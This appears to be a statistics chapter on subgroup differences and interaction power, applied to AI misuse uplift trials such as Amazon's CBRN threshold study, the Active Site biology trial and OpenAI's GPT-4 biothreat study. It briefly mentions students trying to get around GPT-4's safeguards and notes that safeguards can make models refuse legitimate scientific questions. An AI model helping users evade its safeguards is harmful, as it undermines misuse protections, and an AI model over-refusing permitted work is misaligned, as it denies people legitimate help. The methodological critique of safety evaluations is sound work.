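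The abstracts of 64 medical trials contained 117 claims of subgroup differences, of which only 46 (39%) were supported by a significant interaction test. Of those 46, the researchers had planned 13 in advance and had adjusted only one for the number of tests. By 2016, researchers had tried to confirm only five of the 46 in later trials or meta-analyses, and none of the five attempts found a significant difference.

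Five replication attempts are too few to estimate how many claims are false, and later studies can miss a real difference. But if half of the claims were true and every attempt to replicate a true claim succeeded, all five attempts would fail only about 3% of the time. The other 41 claims remain untested, and Schandelmaier and colleagues describe attempts to replicate such findings as extremely rare.

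### Corrections and their cost

The simplest way to limit false positives from many comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the p-value threshold for each drops from 0.05 to 0.005. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to find. The table shows how it lowers the power of a test that would have 80% power if it were the only one.

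| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction, if independent | Bonferroni threshold | Power of each test after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.0125 | 62% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 41% |

Interaction tests in small trials start with much less than 80% power, as the next section explains, so they have little to spare.

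Holm's method recovers some of the statistical power lost with Bonferroni while keeping the same limit on false positives. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.02 and 0.30. Under Bonferroni, only the first is significant, because the others exceed 0.0125. Under Holm, the first three are significant, because the second and third are below 0.0167 and 0.025. Holm has no advantage when only one test is promising, because the smallest p-value has the same threshold under both methods.

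A global test of homogeneity asks a single question, which is whether the effects in all the subgroups vary more than chance would explain. For subgroups that do not overlap, a common version adds up the squared distance of each subgroup's effect from their weighted average:

Q = Σ (dⱼ − d̄)² / SEⱼ²

If all the true effects are equal, Q should be close to the number of subgroups minus one. A much larger value is evidence that the effects differ, but it doesn't show which subgroups differ. The test can also miss a difference confined to one subgroup, because Q combines the variation from all of them.

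Subgroups often overlap, since the same person can be young, inexperienced and good with chatbots. Bornkamp and colleagues handle this by finding the subgroup whose effect departs most from the overall effect, relative to its standard error, and estimating how large that departure would be by chance. They estimate an effect for each patient, then randomly flip the signs of the patients' deviations from the overall effect, which removes any systematic pattern. They find the largest departure again and repeat the process hundreds of times. In simulated trials of 500 patients with over 3,000 subgroups, this method kept false positives close to the intended rate. It detected real differences more often than the Bonferroni correction, which was too strict because it ignored the overlap.

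### Uplift in one domain out of four

The distinction between separate tests and a direct comparison matters for one of the largest misuse studies so far. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon. In the study, 527 non-experts recruited as "red teams" wrote attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Experts then graded the plans on paper without knowing which ones involved the model.

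The study measured two kinds of uplift. For "generative" uplift, it compared plans from people who used the model with plans from people who used only the internet. For "revisionist" uplift, a crossover group wrote plans with the internet on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. In each domain, each of the three groups had 35 to 49 people.

A domain showed "material uplift" if at least one rating met two requirements for both kinds of uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and it had to be at least 10% of the rating's range. Only the radiological domain qualified, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that uplift is "domain-dependent".

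The rule therefore corrected for multiple testing. This was necessary because experts gave nine kinds of rating, five of them separately for each stage of a plan, and any one could trigger the finding. The paper does not state how many tests the correction covered, or whether it covered each domain separately or all four together, so readers can't work out the threshold.

Requiring both kinds of uplift gives further protection, but less than two independent tests would, because both comparisons used the crossover group's first-day plans as controls. If those plans happened to be weak, both kinds of uplift would look larger. Revisionist uplift may also include improvements that people would have made anyway, because no group revised its plans without the model. The evidence for the radiological domain is also less clear than its pass in the results table suggests. A pass requires both kinds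 of uplift, but the accompanying text describes only generative uplift for that domain.

The study reports no test of one domain against another. Amazon did not need one for its immediate purpose of deciding whether the model crossed a threshold in each domain, because separate tests address that. But the claim that uplift differs between domains rests on one domain passing and three failing, which repeats the mistake of comparing significance, with a stricter criterion. At least one domain failed only narrowly, since revisionist uplift on the operational ratings in the chemical domain came close to the threshold.

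Under a demanding rule, a single domain out of four can easily pass by chance. Suppose the model gave the same real uplift in all four domains, and each had an independent one-in-four chance of passing. Exactly one domain would pass in 42% of studies. The true chance of passing is unknown, but a single pass among four does not show that the other three domains had less uplift.

A global test on a rating common to all four domains would show whether the gains varied more than chance would explain. Even a significant result would not identify the cause, because the participants' prior coursework and the tasks also differed by domain, and largely different panels of technical experts did the grading.

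Amazon later trained the model to resist the radiological misuse the study had identified and strengthened its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The changes may have worked, but a domain that exceeded the thresholds partly by chance would also tend to score lower the second time. The researchers would have had to retest the original model as well to separate the two explanations.

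## How many participants a test of different benefit needs

The interaction test rarely gives a false positive, but in a small trial it misses most real differences in benefit between groups. A trial with just enough participants to measure the average gain from AI usually needs several times as many to compare the gains of two groups.

### The standard error of a difference in gains

Suppose N people take part, half of them have AI, and half of each arm are novices. That makes four cells of N/4 people. If individual scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n scores has a variance of σ²/n. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives two standard errors from this variance in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

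The average effect is the difference between two arm means, each from N/2 people. The variances add up, even though we subtract one mean from the other:

Variance of the average effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so SE = 2σ/√N

The interaction compares two gains, so it involves four means, each from N/4 people:

Variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so SE = 4σ/√N

Each group's gain comes from half the participants, which multiplies its standard error by √2. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gain.

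### Four times as many, or sixteen

A test has 80% power at the 5% significance level when the true effect is 2.8 times its standard error. To detect a difference in gains as large as the average gain with the same power, researchers must halve the standard error. This takes four times as many participants, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. A difference half as large as the average gain takes sixteen times as many. The multiple is 4/r², where r is the difference in gains divided by the average gain.

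The average gain is 20 points in every row of this table. The last column is for a trial with just enough participants to have 80% power to detect the average gain, and it includes only significant results in the right direction.

| Gains in the two groups | Difference | Participants needed, compared with the average effect | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 40 | The same | 80% |
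| 30 and 10 | 20 | 4 times | 29% |
| 25 and 15 | 10 | 16 times | 10% |
| 22 and 18 | 4 | 100 times | 5% |

Medical statisticians knew this long before Gelman's post. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues give the fourfold figure and the 29% for an interaction as large as the overall effect in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004). Brookes and colleagues had also found in their 2001 simulations that an interaction half that size needs about 16 times as many participants. They warned that the "rule of four", already in common use, was far too low for the smaller interactions that researchers should usually expect.

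Trial planners still get this wrong. A recent protocol for a trial of male infertility treatment, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, sets a sample of about 860, enough to detect a 10-point average effect with 80% power after dropouts. It acknowledges that interaction tests have less power, but still claims enough to detect a 10-point difference between two groups of patients. The power for that test is about 29%, even if the groups are equal in size (second row of the table).

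Suppose an earlier trial of 100 novices, 50 in each arm, had 80% power to detect their gain, and researchers now want to show that experts gain less. A trial of both groups would need 400 people if experts gain nothing and 800 if they gain 30% as much as novices, based on calculations from the research-methods blog Data Colada for this kind of design.

### Objections to the sixteenfold figure

The number sixteen combines a result about standard errors with a guess that an interaction is half as large as the average effect. Several critics, including readers of the 2018 post, have questioned that guess. Gelman replied that half was a useful starting point and that the right multiple depends on the application. In a follow-up post, Gelman (2023) added that if one group gained 40 and the other nothing, he would probably report the two effects separately and have little interest in their average.

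The claim that AI helps novices and does nothing for experts is therefore the easiest version to test, because it implies a large interaction. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, the two education groups' gains differed by about 0.39 of the average gain, so detecting that difference required about 26 times as many participants as detecting the average gain. The trial could still detect it because the average gain was about one SD, which roughly 30 people would have been enough to detect. The difference therefore required about 780 participants, and the trial had 1,174.

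One reader of the follow-up post proposed leaving effect sizes out of the rule. Researchers would say only that the confidence interval for the interaction is at least twice as wide as the one for the average effect, then apply their own expectations about the interaction's size. This is the safest version because the rule itself assumes nothing about how much the gains differ.

The sixteenfold requirement still holds if a regression codes both AI access and group membership as −1 or +1. This coding gives every coefficient the same standard error, so coefficients of equal size have equal power, as a post on the blog rdoodles explains (*Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect*, 2019). But the coefficient for AI is half the average gain, while the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference in gains. Gains of 25 and 15 produce coefficients of 10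 and 2.5. Because the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the AI coefficient and has the same standard error, it needs sixteen times the sample. This is also why Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, links the fourfold rule to interactions of half the size and the sixteenfold rule to interactions of a quarter of the size. He measures size differently, but the number of people is the same.

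Cruces and colleagues used 0 and 1 coding, which makes the coefficient for AI one group's gain. That coefficient has a standard error of 2√2σ/√N, so the interaction's standard error is only √2 times as large. Readers who compare the two may think the interaction test is more powerful than it is, but the coding doesn't change how many people it takes to distinguish a gain of 25 from a gain of 15.

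Another commenter thought sixteen was too low. Participants do not always comply with their assigned condition, and researchers measure the grouping variable with error. Together, these problems shrink an interaction more than they shrink an average effect.

### What 160 participants can detect

In the invented trial, the success rates in the four cells were 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, with 40 people in each. A success rate p among n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the variance of the interaction is

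(0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21)/40 = 0.019

The square root is 0.138, or 13.8 percentage points. The average gain is half the sum of the two groups' gains, so its standard error is half as large, 0.069. (Comparing the arms without separating novices from experienced people would give 0.076, because differences in experience would then add to the noise.)

Multiplying the standard errors by 2.8 gives the smallest effects the trial could detect with 80% power. It could detect an average gain of about 19 points or more, so it is a reasonable size for testing a tool that adds 20. But a difference in gain between subgroups would have to be at least about 39 points for the trial to detect it. Detecting a 10-point difference would require about 2,400 people.

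The next table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, assuming the same success rates and four cells of equal size. The first row is the median size of the studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on, and the last row is close to the size of the largest study.

| Participants | Smallest average gain detectable with 80% power | Smallest difference in gain detectable with 80% power |
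|---|---|---|
| 110 | 23 points | 47 points |
| 160 | 19 points | 39 points |
| 500 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 2,400 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 7 points |

A confidence interval shows this imprecision better than a p-value. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, medicine's main guideline for reporting trials, recommends that researchers who test an interaction report the estimated difference in effects with its interval. In the invented trial, novices and experienced people had identical observed gains, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −27 to +27 points, so the true gain for novices could be much larger or much smaller than for experienced people.

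A stricter significance threshold requires an even larger sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names power for interactions as a particular concern and proposes a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. At that threshold, a trial of 160 people would have 80% power to detect only a difference of about 50 points or more, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 4,000 people.

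### Unequal groups and split scores

All these figures assume that the two groups are the same size. If a share p of participants belongs to one group and the rest to the other, the variance of the interaction is

4σ²/(p(1 − p)N)

The required sample is smallest when p is one half. In *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) used this formula to plan samples for one interaction at 80% power.

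| Split between the groups | Participants needed | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 512 | 1.0 |
| 40/60 | 532 | 1.04 |
| 30/70 | 608 | 1.2 |
| 20/80 | 798 | 1.6 |
| 10/90 | 1,418 | 2.8 |

A mild imbalance in group sizes raises the smallest detectable difference only a little, but a severe one raises it a lot because most of the uncertainty comes from the small group. If only 16 of the 160 people in the invented trial were experienced, 8 in each arm, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 39 points to about 70. Recruiting 10,000 more novices would barely help, since the experienced group's gain would still have a standard error of 24 points. In AI trials, experts are usually the scarce group, so the number of experts largely determines how small a difference the trial can detect.

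Brookes and colleagues' claim that the interaction test is robust to the relative sizes of the subgroups applies to its false-positive rate, not its power.

Researchers may also end up with a different split than they planned. If they plan for 20% experts but recruit only 5%, power falls from 80% to about a third. Reichmann and colleagues found that fixed quotas for each group prevent this but slow recruitment and may make the sample less representative.

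Many subgroups come from splitting a continuous variable, such as test scores or years of experience. A median split discards information because it treats a participant just above the median the same as the highest one, and differently from someone just below. If the variable follows a bell curve and the gain from AI changes with it at a steady rate, a test using the split needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many people as a test using the original values. With the same number of people, splitting at the median reduces 80% power to about 61%. Comparing the top quarter with everyone else takes about 1.86 times as many people as using the original values.

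In the consulting experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported gains for the top and bottom halves of participants, whereas Caplin and colleagues estimated how the gain from AI changed with each standard deviation of ability. Estimating a trend this way usually makes better use of the data, but it can mislead if the relationship is far from a straight line, for example if only the very best participants gain. Researchers can check for this by plotting the gains or fitting a curve, although a curve needs more participants because it has more quantities to estimate.

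### Exaggerated and reversed differences

Low power also distorts significant results. In the invented trial, an estimated difference must be at least 1.96 × 13.8 = 27 points to be significant. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant estimate is at least 2.7 times the true difference or has the wrong sign. Preregistering the test prevents researchers from choosing among many comparisons, but it does not reduce this distortion.

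In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed two measures of how misleading a significant result can be. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average factor by which a significant result overstates the size of the true effect, ignoring the result's sign. The Type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign. The values for the invented trial, which has a standard error of 13.8 points, are as follows.

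| True difference in gain | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results | Exaggeration ratio | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 33 points | 6.5 | 15% |
| 10 points | 11% | 34 points | 3.4 | 3% |
| 20 points | 31% | 36 points | 1.8 | Under 1% |
| 40 points | 83% | 44 points | 1.1 | Under 1% |

In a trial this small, the average significant result is nearly the same size whether the true difference is 5, 10 or 20 points, because the significance threshold largely determines that size. A significant 34-point difference is therefore very weak evidence of how large the true difference is. If novices really gain 5 points more than experienced people, about one in seven significant results would show experienced people gaining more.

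A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but makes the exaggeration in significant results worse. At a threshold of 0.005, only differences of about 39 points or more would be significant, so a true 10-point difference would appear at least about 3.9 times its actual size if it reached significance.

Significant results from weak tests are also more likely to be flukes. Suppose one in ten of the differences researchers test is truly 10 points and the rest are zero. About 20% of the significant results would come from real differences with 160 participants, compared with about 64% with 2,400.

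Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating these errors after a study as well as before it. The results depend on the true effect, which is unknown, and the table shows how much they change with the assumed effect. Researchers have to base a plausible assumption on other evidence, because using the trial's own inflated estimate would make the exaggeration look small.

The method is disputed. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures do not help researchers design or interpret studies, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a minimum worth caring about. In the invented trial, for example, showing that novices gain at least 10 points more would require an estimate above about 37 points rather than 27. Even Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use the tools, because he prefers not to summarise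 results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the original paper recommends them. Even so, as long as researchers report or emphasise differences because they are significant, the differences readers see from small trials will be too large on average.

An exaggerated estimate can also lead the next trial to recruit too few people. Suppose a second team reads that novices gained 34 points more and recruits about 210 people, enough to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. If the true difference is 10 points, their trial has only a 13% chance of a significant result, and they would probably conclude that the first finding was false.

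## What a finding of no uplift in a group can show

A non-significant result in a small trial supports the claim that AI did not help a group, or that experience made no difference, only if the data rule out an uplift large enough to matter, and data from small trials seldom do.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial so far of AI assistance for biology novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the 76 in the control arm could use only the internet. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three of the "core" tasks.

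Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) succeeded, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, that arm would have had the higher success rate.

The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial of about 150 people could detect with 90% power. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Both arms did far worse. Given the control arm's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would miss an effect of that size nearly two times in three.

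The confidence interval shows which uplifts the result argues against.

| Possible uplift | Inside the 95% interval? |
|---|---|
| 21.6 points, as the researchers assumed in planning | No |
| 15 points, as the forecasters predicted | No |
| 5 points | Yes |
| Success 2.25 times as likely, as the forecasters predicted | Yes |

The last row uses the interval for the ratio of the two success rates, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore contradicts the forecast of a 15-point gain but not the forecast that AI would more than double the success rate. Part of the surprise was that novices did worse than expected, with or without AI.

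Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). That comparison is weaker than its p-value suggests, because people who stay to the end are no longer a fully randomised group, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. These results overlap as evidence, since anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

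Hong and colleagues' main result was no significant uplift among novices. They do not claim that AI does not help novices, and it would be wrong to summarize the result that way.

### Three subgroup tests on one task

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of AI depended on participants' nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or experience with AI. With only nine successes on the main outcome, they could not usefully divide the participants, so they ran these tests on cell culture alone. They had specified all three before learning who was in which arm. (They also looked at how much people used AI, which the section on errors in sorting participants by skill takes up.)

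The table gives odds ratios per standard deviation (SD). In the first row, 1.95 means that each additional SD of reasoning ability nearly doubled the odds of success in the control arm. The fourth column gives the interaction, which is the factor by which AI's effect on the odds changes with each additional SD.

| Characteristic | Control arm | AI arm | Ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
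| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 (1.11–3.44) | 1.84 (0.94–3.62) | 0.94 (0.39–2.27) | 0.90 |
| Biology experience | 1.21 (0.75–1.95) | 0.82 (0.50–1.36) | 0.68 (0.34–1.36) | 0.27 |
| AI experience | 1.35 (0.84–2.17) | 0.78 (0.46–1.31) | 0.57 (0.28–1.16) | 0.12 |

The odds ratios between reasoning ability and success are almost equal in the two arms, and the interaction test gives no support for a difference. This holds even though reasoning ability significantly predicted success in the control arm (p = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (p = 0.075).

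It gives hardly any support for the absence of a difference either. Readers can check the interval from the two arms' results. On the logarithmic scale, the odds ratios have standard errors of about 0.289 and 0.344, so the standard error of their difference is

√(0.289² + 0.344²) = 0.449

The log of 0.94 is about −0.06. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.449, then converting back, gives 0.39 to 2.27, the published interval.

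Suppose AI doubles the odds of success for someone of average reasoning ability. The next table shows which effects would then be consistent with that interval for people one SD below and one SD above the average.

| True ratio per SD | Odds multiplied by, one SD below | Odds multiplied by, one SD above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (lower limit) | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.94 (estimate) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.27 (upper limit) | 0.9 | 4.5 |

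The interval ranges from AI helping weaker reasoners enormously and slightly harming stronger ones to the reverse. A p-value of 0.90 means only that the estimate happened to fall close to no difference, so it is not strong evidence that reasoning ability makes no difference.

The test would have had 80% power only if the true ratio per SD was about 3.5 or higher, or about 0.29 or lower. Even if AI had completely removed the advantage of better reasoning, the ratio would have been 1/1.95, or 0.51, and the test would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

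Another problem is that the researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it. The scores are therefore not a baseline measure, and they leave out most of the people who dropped out. Eight weeks of laboratory work probably had little effect on nonverbal reasoning, but the missing dropouts could matter more if AI affected who stayed.

For biology experience, the trial can't show whether AI helps experts more or less, because the participants were all novices. Nobody could join with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. On a 30-point scale of experience, the arms averaged 4.4 and 5.0, with an SD of just under 5, so the test compares people who had done almost nothing with people who had done slightly more. Someone scoring 25 would be over four SDs above the average. If the trend continued unchanged that far, raising the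 limits of the interval to the fourth power would give a range from 0.01 to 3.4 for the ratio of AI's effect on that person to its effect on the average participant.

The evidence for a difference is strongest for AI experience. The estimate suggests that people with more experience of AI gained less from it, contrary to what the AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected. But if there were no real differences, at least one of three independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.12 or lower about 32% of the time. Before randomisation, all participants had also taken a four-hour course on using AI, which may have reduced the difference between experienced and inexperienced users.

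Hong and colleagues correctly conclude that they identified no subgroups with substantially different effects, but this does not show that no such subgroups exist.

### Experts and students with GPT-4

An older study shows the same difficulty with two groups that did differ in expertise. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five research questions, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 10.

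Access to GPT-4 raised experts' mean accuracy by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI summarised the study as finding "at most a mild uplift".

The results do not support the words "at most". With 25 people per cell, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only for a gain of about 0.7 SD or more. Correcting for all 50 comparisons (five measures, five questions and two groups) would raise that threshold to more than 1.1 SD. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. An upper limit on uplift has to come from the top of a confidence interval, because a non-significant result does not provide one.

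In a footnote, OpenAI stated that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction needless and inappropriate, and argued that it hid a result that should count as significant. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described Marcus's argument as the core objection to the report and asked whether statistical significance was the right standard.

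Both sides have a point. A researcher who makes dozens of comparisons and highlights the best one needs to correct for the number of comparisons. But the study was meant to warn of danger, and a single test of total accuracy in each group, chosen in advance, would have done that much better than many weak tests. Dropping the correction after seeing the results is not equivalent to having planned that test.

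The results also don't establish that GPT-4 helped experts more than students. Their gains in accuracy differ by 0.63 points. Assuming scores were about equally spread in all four cells, that difference could be significant at the 5% level only if the SD within each cell was below about 0.8 points. With an SD that small, the experts' gain of 0.88 points would have been nearly four standard errors from zero, enough to remain significant after a correction for more than 100 tests. It was not significant after OpenAI's correction, so the SD was almost certainly too large for the difference between the groups to be significant.

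Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret because the two groups used different versions of the model. Experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also found that the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, and declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

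These results are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the first half of 2025 gave novices a clear uplift on computer-based biology tasks, so the weak result for students in 2024 is little evidence of how much later models can help them.

### Tasks that almost nobody completes

A group can appear to gain nothing because the task is too hard for its members with or without AI. This floor effect is more likely when the outcome requires several successes in a row. Someone with a 40% chance of success at each of three independent tasks completes all three 6.4% of the time.

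When few participants would succeed without AI, even a useful AI system changes few outcomes. In a trial the size of Active Site's, doubling the odds of success would raise a starting rate of 50% to 67%, and the trial would have about 68% power to detect this. At the actual starting rate of 6.6%, the power to detect a doubling of the odds was about half that.

Floor effects can also create a false contrast between groups. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success for everyone on a task that 50% of experienced people and 1% of novices can do alone. With AI, the rates become 67% and 2%. In a trial with 40 people from each group in each arm, there is a 30% chance that no novice in either arm succeeds. Researchers might then report that AI helped experienced people and did nothing for novices, although it doubled the odds for both.

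If none of 40 novices succeeds with AI, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, using a one-sided 95% limit. An employer might consider that rate negligible, but it might matter for a task related to mass harm, which far more novices than specialists might attempt.

OpenAI's study had a similar problem at the top of its scale. Strictly, only a score of 10 meant a complete answer, but on most questions so few participants scored 9 or 10 that comparisons at those levels were uninformative. The scoring rules probably made this worse, because participants who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same part of the answer.

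A time limit can also hide differences. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five researchers reproduce results from 20 published papers. Sessions without an AI agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one, but the true ratio is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the aided ones did. The average effect was significant, but Nadgir and colleagues considered their sample too small to seriously investigate whether the benefit differed, for example between academic fields.

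The best remedy for a floor effect is a pilot study that reveals it in time to make the task easier. Another is to record partial progress, which uses information from the many people who failed at different points. Hong and colleagues modelled how far each person got in each of four tasks and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Partial progress is weaker evidence about misuse than completion, however, because getting further matters only if some of those people would eventually finish.

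### How to show that an uplift is small

Researchers can show that an uplift is smaller than some stated amount, which is usually what a decision requires. Marcus also objected that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, and this is true of an effect of exactly zero, since no finite trial can exclude every tiny uplift.

They begin by choosing a margin, m, which is the smallest uplift that would matter. An ordinary test assumes that AI has no effect and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller. A full equivalence test does this in both directions, to exclude large benefits and large harms. In misuse research only the benefit to the user matters, so one direction is enough. If d is the measured uplift, the test succeeds at the 5% level when

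d + 1.645 × SE < m

The main outcome of the Active Site trial has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the left-hand side is −1.4 + 7.1 = 5.7. The trial would pass with a margin of 6 points but not 5.

Researchers must choose the margin before seeing the results, or they could pick one that their interval happens to exclude. They must also state whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. For example, the interval for Active Site's novices excludes a 10-point uplift but not a doubling of the success rate.

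If AI truly makes no difference, an 80% chance of excluding an uplift requires approximately the total number of people shown in the next table, split equally between the two arms.

| Success rate in both arms | To exclude 5 points | To exclude 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 560 | 140 |
| 20% | 1,580 | 400 |
| 50% | 2,470 | 620 |

These sample sizes are for one group, so a claim that AI helps neither novices nor experts would need that many people from each. The table also shows that an absolute uplift is easy to exclude when the baseline rate is near the floor, which is another reason to look at the ratio too. Excluding a doubling from 6% to 12% would take about 800 people.

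Showing that two groups gain equally takes even more people. With data like Active Site's, researchers would need about 4,400 people for an 80% chance of showing that reasoning ability hardly changes the benefit of AI, meaning that the true ratio per SD lies between 0.8 and 1.25, even if that ratio was exactly 1. A wider range, from 0.5 to 2, would still take about 460 people, compared with the 127 who took the reasoning test.

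A more direct approach is a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a probability for each possible effect size. Hong and colleagues fitted such a model to all five tasks after seeing that few people had completed the main outcome. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. Fitting a normal distribution to that range on the log scale gives roughly a 13% chance that AI at least doubles success.

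Unlike the simple comparison, this estimate assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so results on one task influence the estimates for the others. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, while the raw success rates give 0.79. Sharing information across tasks is reasonable when so few people succeed, but five tasks provide limited evidence about a typical task.

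Researchers sometimes interpret a null result by calculating the power their trial would have had if the true effect were equal to the observed effect. This "observed power" adds no information because it is the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to about 50% power, and larger p-values to less, so every non-significant result looks underpowered, however large the trial. For the three subgroup tests in the Active Site trial, with p-values of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.90, observed power would be about 34%, 20% and 5%. Hong and colleagues instead calculated power for odds ratios of 2 and 3, which do not depend on the effect they observed.

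### Missed uplift and false alarms

Testing at the 5% level with 80% power makes sense if announcing a treatment that doesn't work is worse than overlooking one that does. OpenAI pointed out that overlooking a real effect may be the worse error when assessing misuse. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, while a missed uplift could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

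One response is to accept more false alarms. If Active Site had used a 20% significance threshold instead of 5%, its power to detect a doubling of the odds would have risen from about 36% to about two thirds. But up to one in five trials of a model that made no difference would then have produced a false alarm.

Reversing the burden of proof is a better response, because it also makes the developer resolve the uncertainty when a trial is too small. A small, noisy trial will probably find no significant uplift under an ordinary test, and the developer can present this as reassuring. If the developer has to pass an equivalence test instead, the same trial can't rule out an uplift as large as the margin, so the developer has to run a larger trial or assume that the uplift may be real.

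A developer with a posterior probability can weigh the costs explicitly. If p is the probability that the uplift exceeds the margin, adding safeguards costs less on average when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed uplift)

If missing an uplift is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p is above 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the margin is a doubling of success on a typical task, for which the Active Site data give a probability of about 13%. The same evidence then justifies acting under the first assumption but not the second.

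False alarms can also do harm, because safeguards can make models refuse legitimate scientific questions, as an organiser of the trial noted on METR's website. He also argued that a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. That reasoning does not apply to a model whose release cannot be reversed. Missing a real uplift does more harm with such a model, so the developer should choose a smaller margin and demand stronger evidence that the uplift is below it.

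## How the choice of scale creates or removes a difference

Larger trials reduce the problems of chance and low power, but they don't resolve the choice of scale. Two researchers with the same data can disagree about whether AI helped novices more if one subtracts success rates and the other divides them.

### Four answers from one trial

In the invented trial, AI raised the success rate from 10% to 30% among novices and from 50% to 70% among experienced participants. The table shows these gains in four common ways.

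| How the gain is expressed | Novices | Experienced | Who gained more | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 20 points | 20 points | Neither | 1.00 |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 1.4 | Novices | 0.18 |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 2.3 | Novices | 0.52 |
| Share of failures that AI prevented | 22% | 40% | Experienced | 0.40 |

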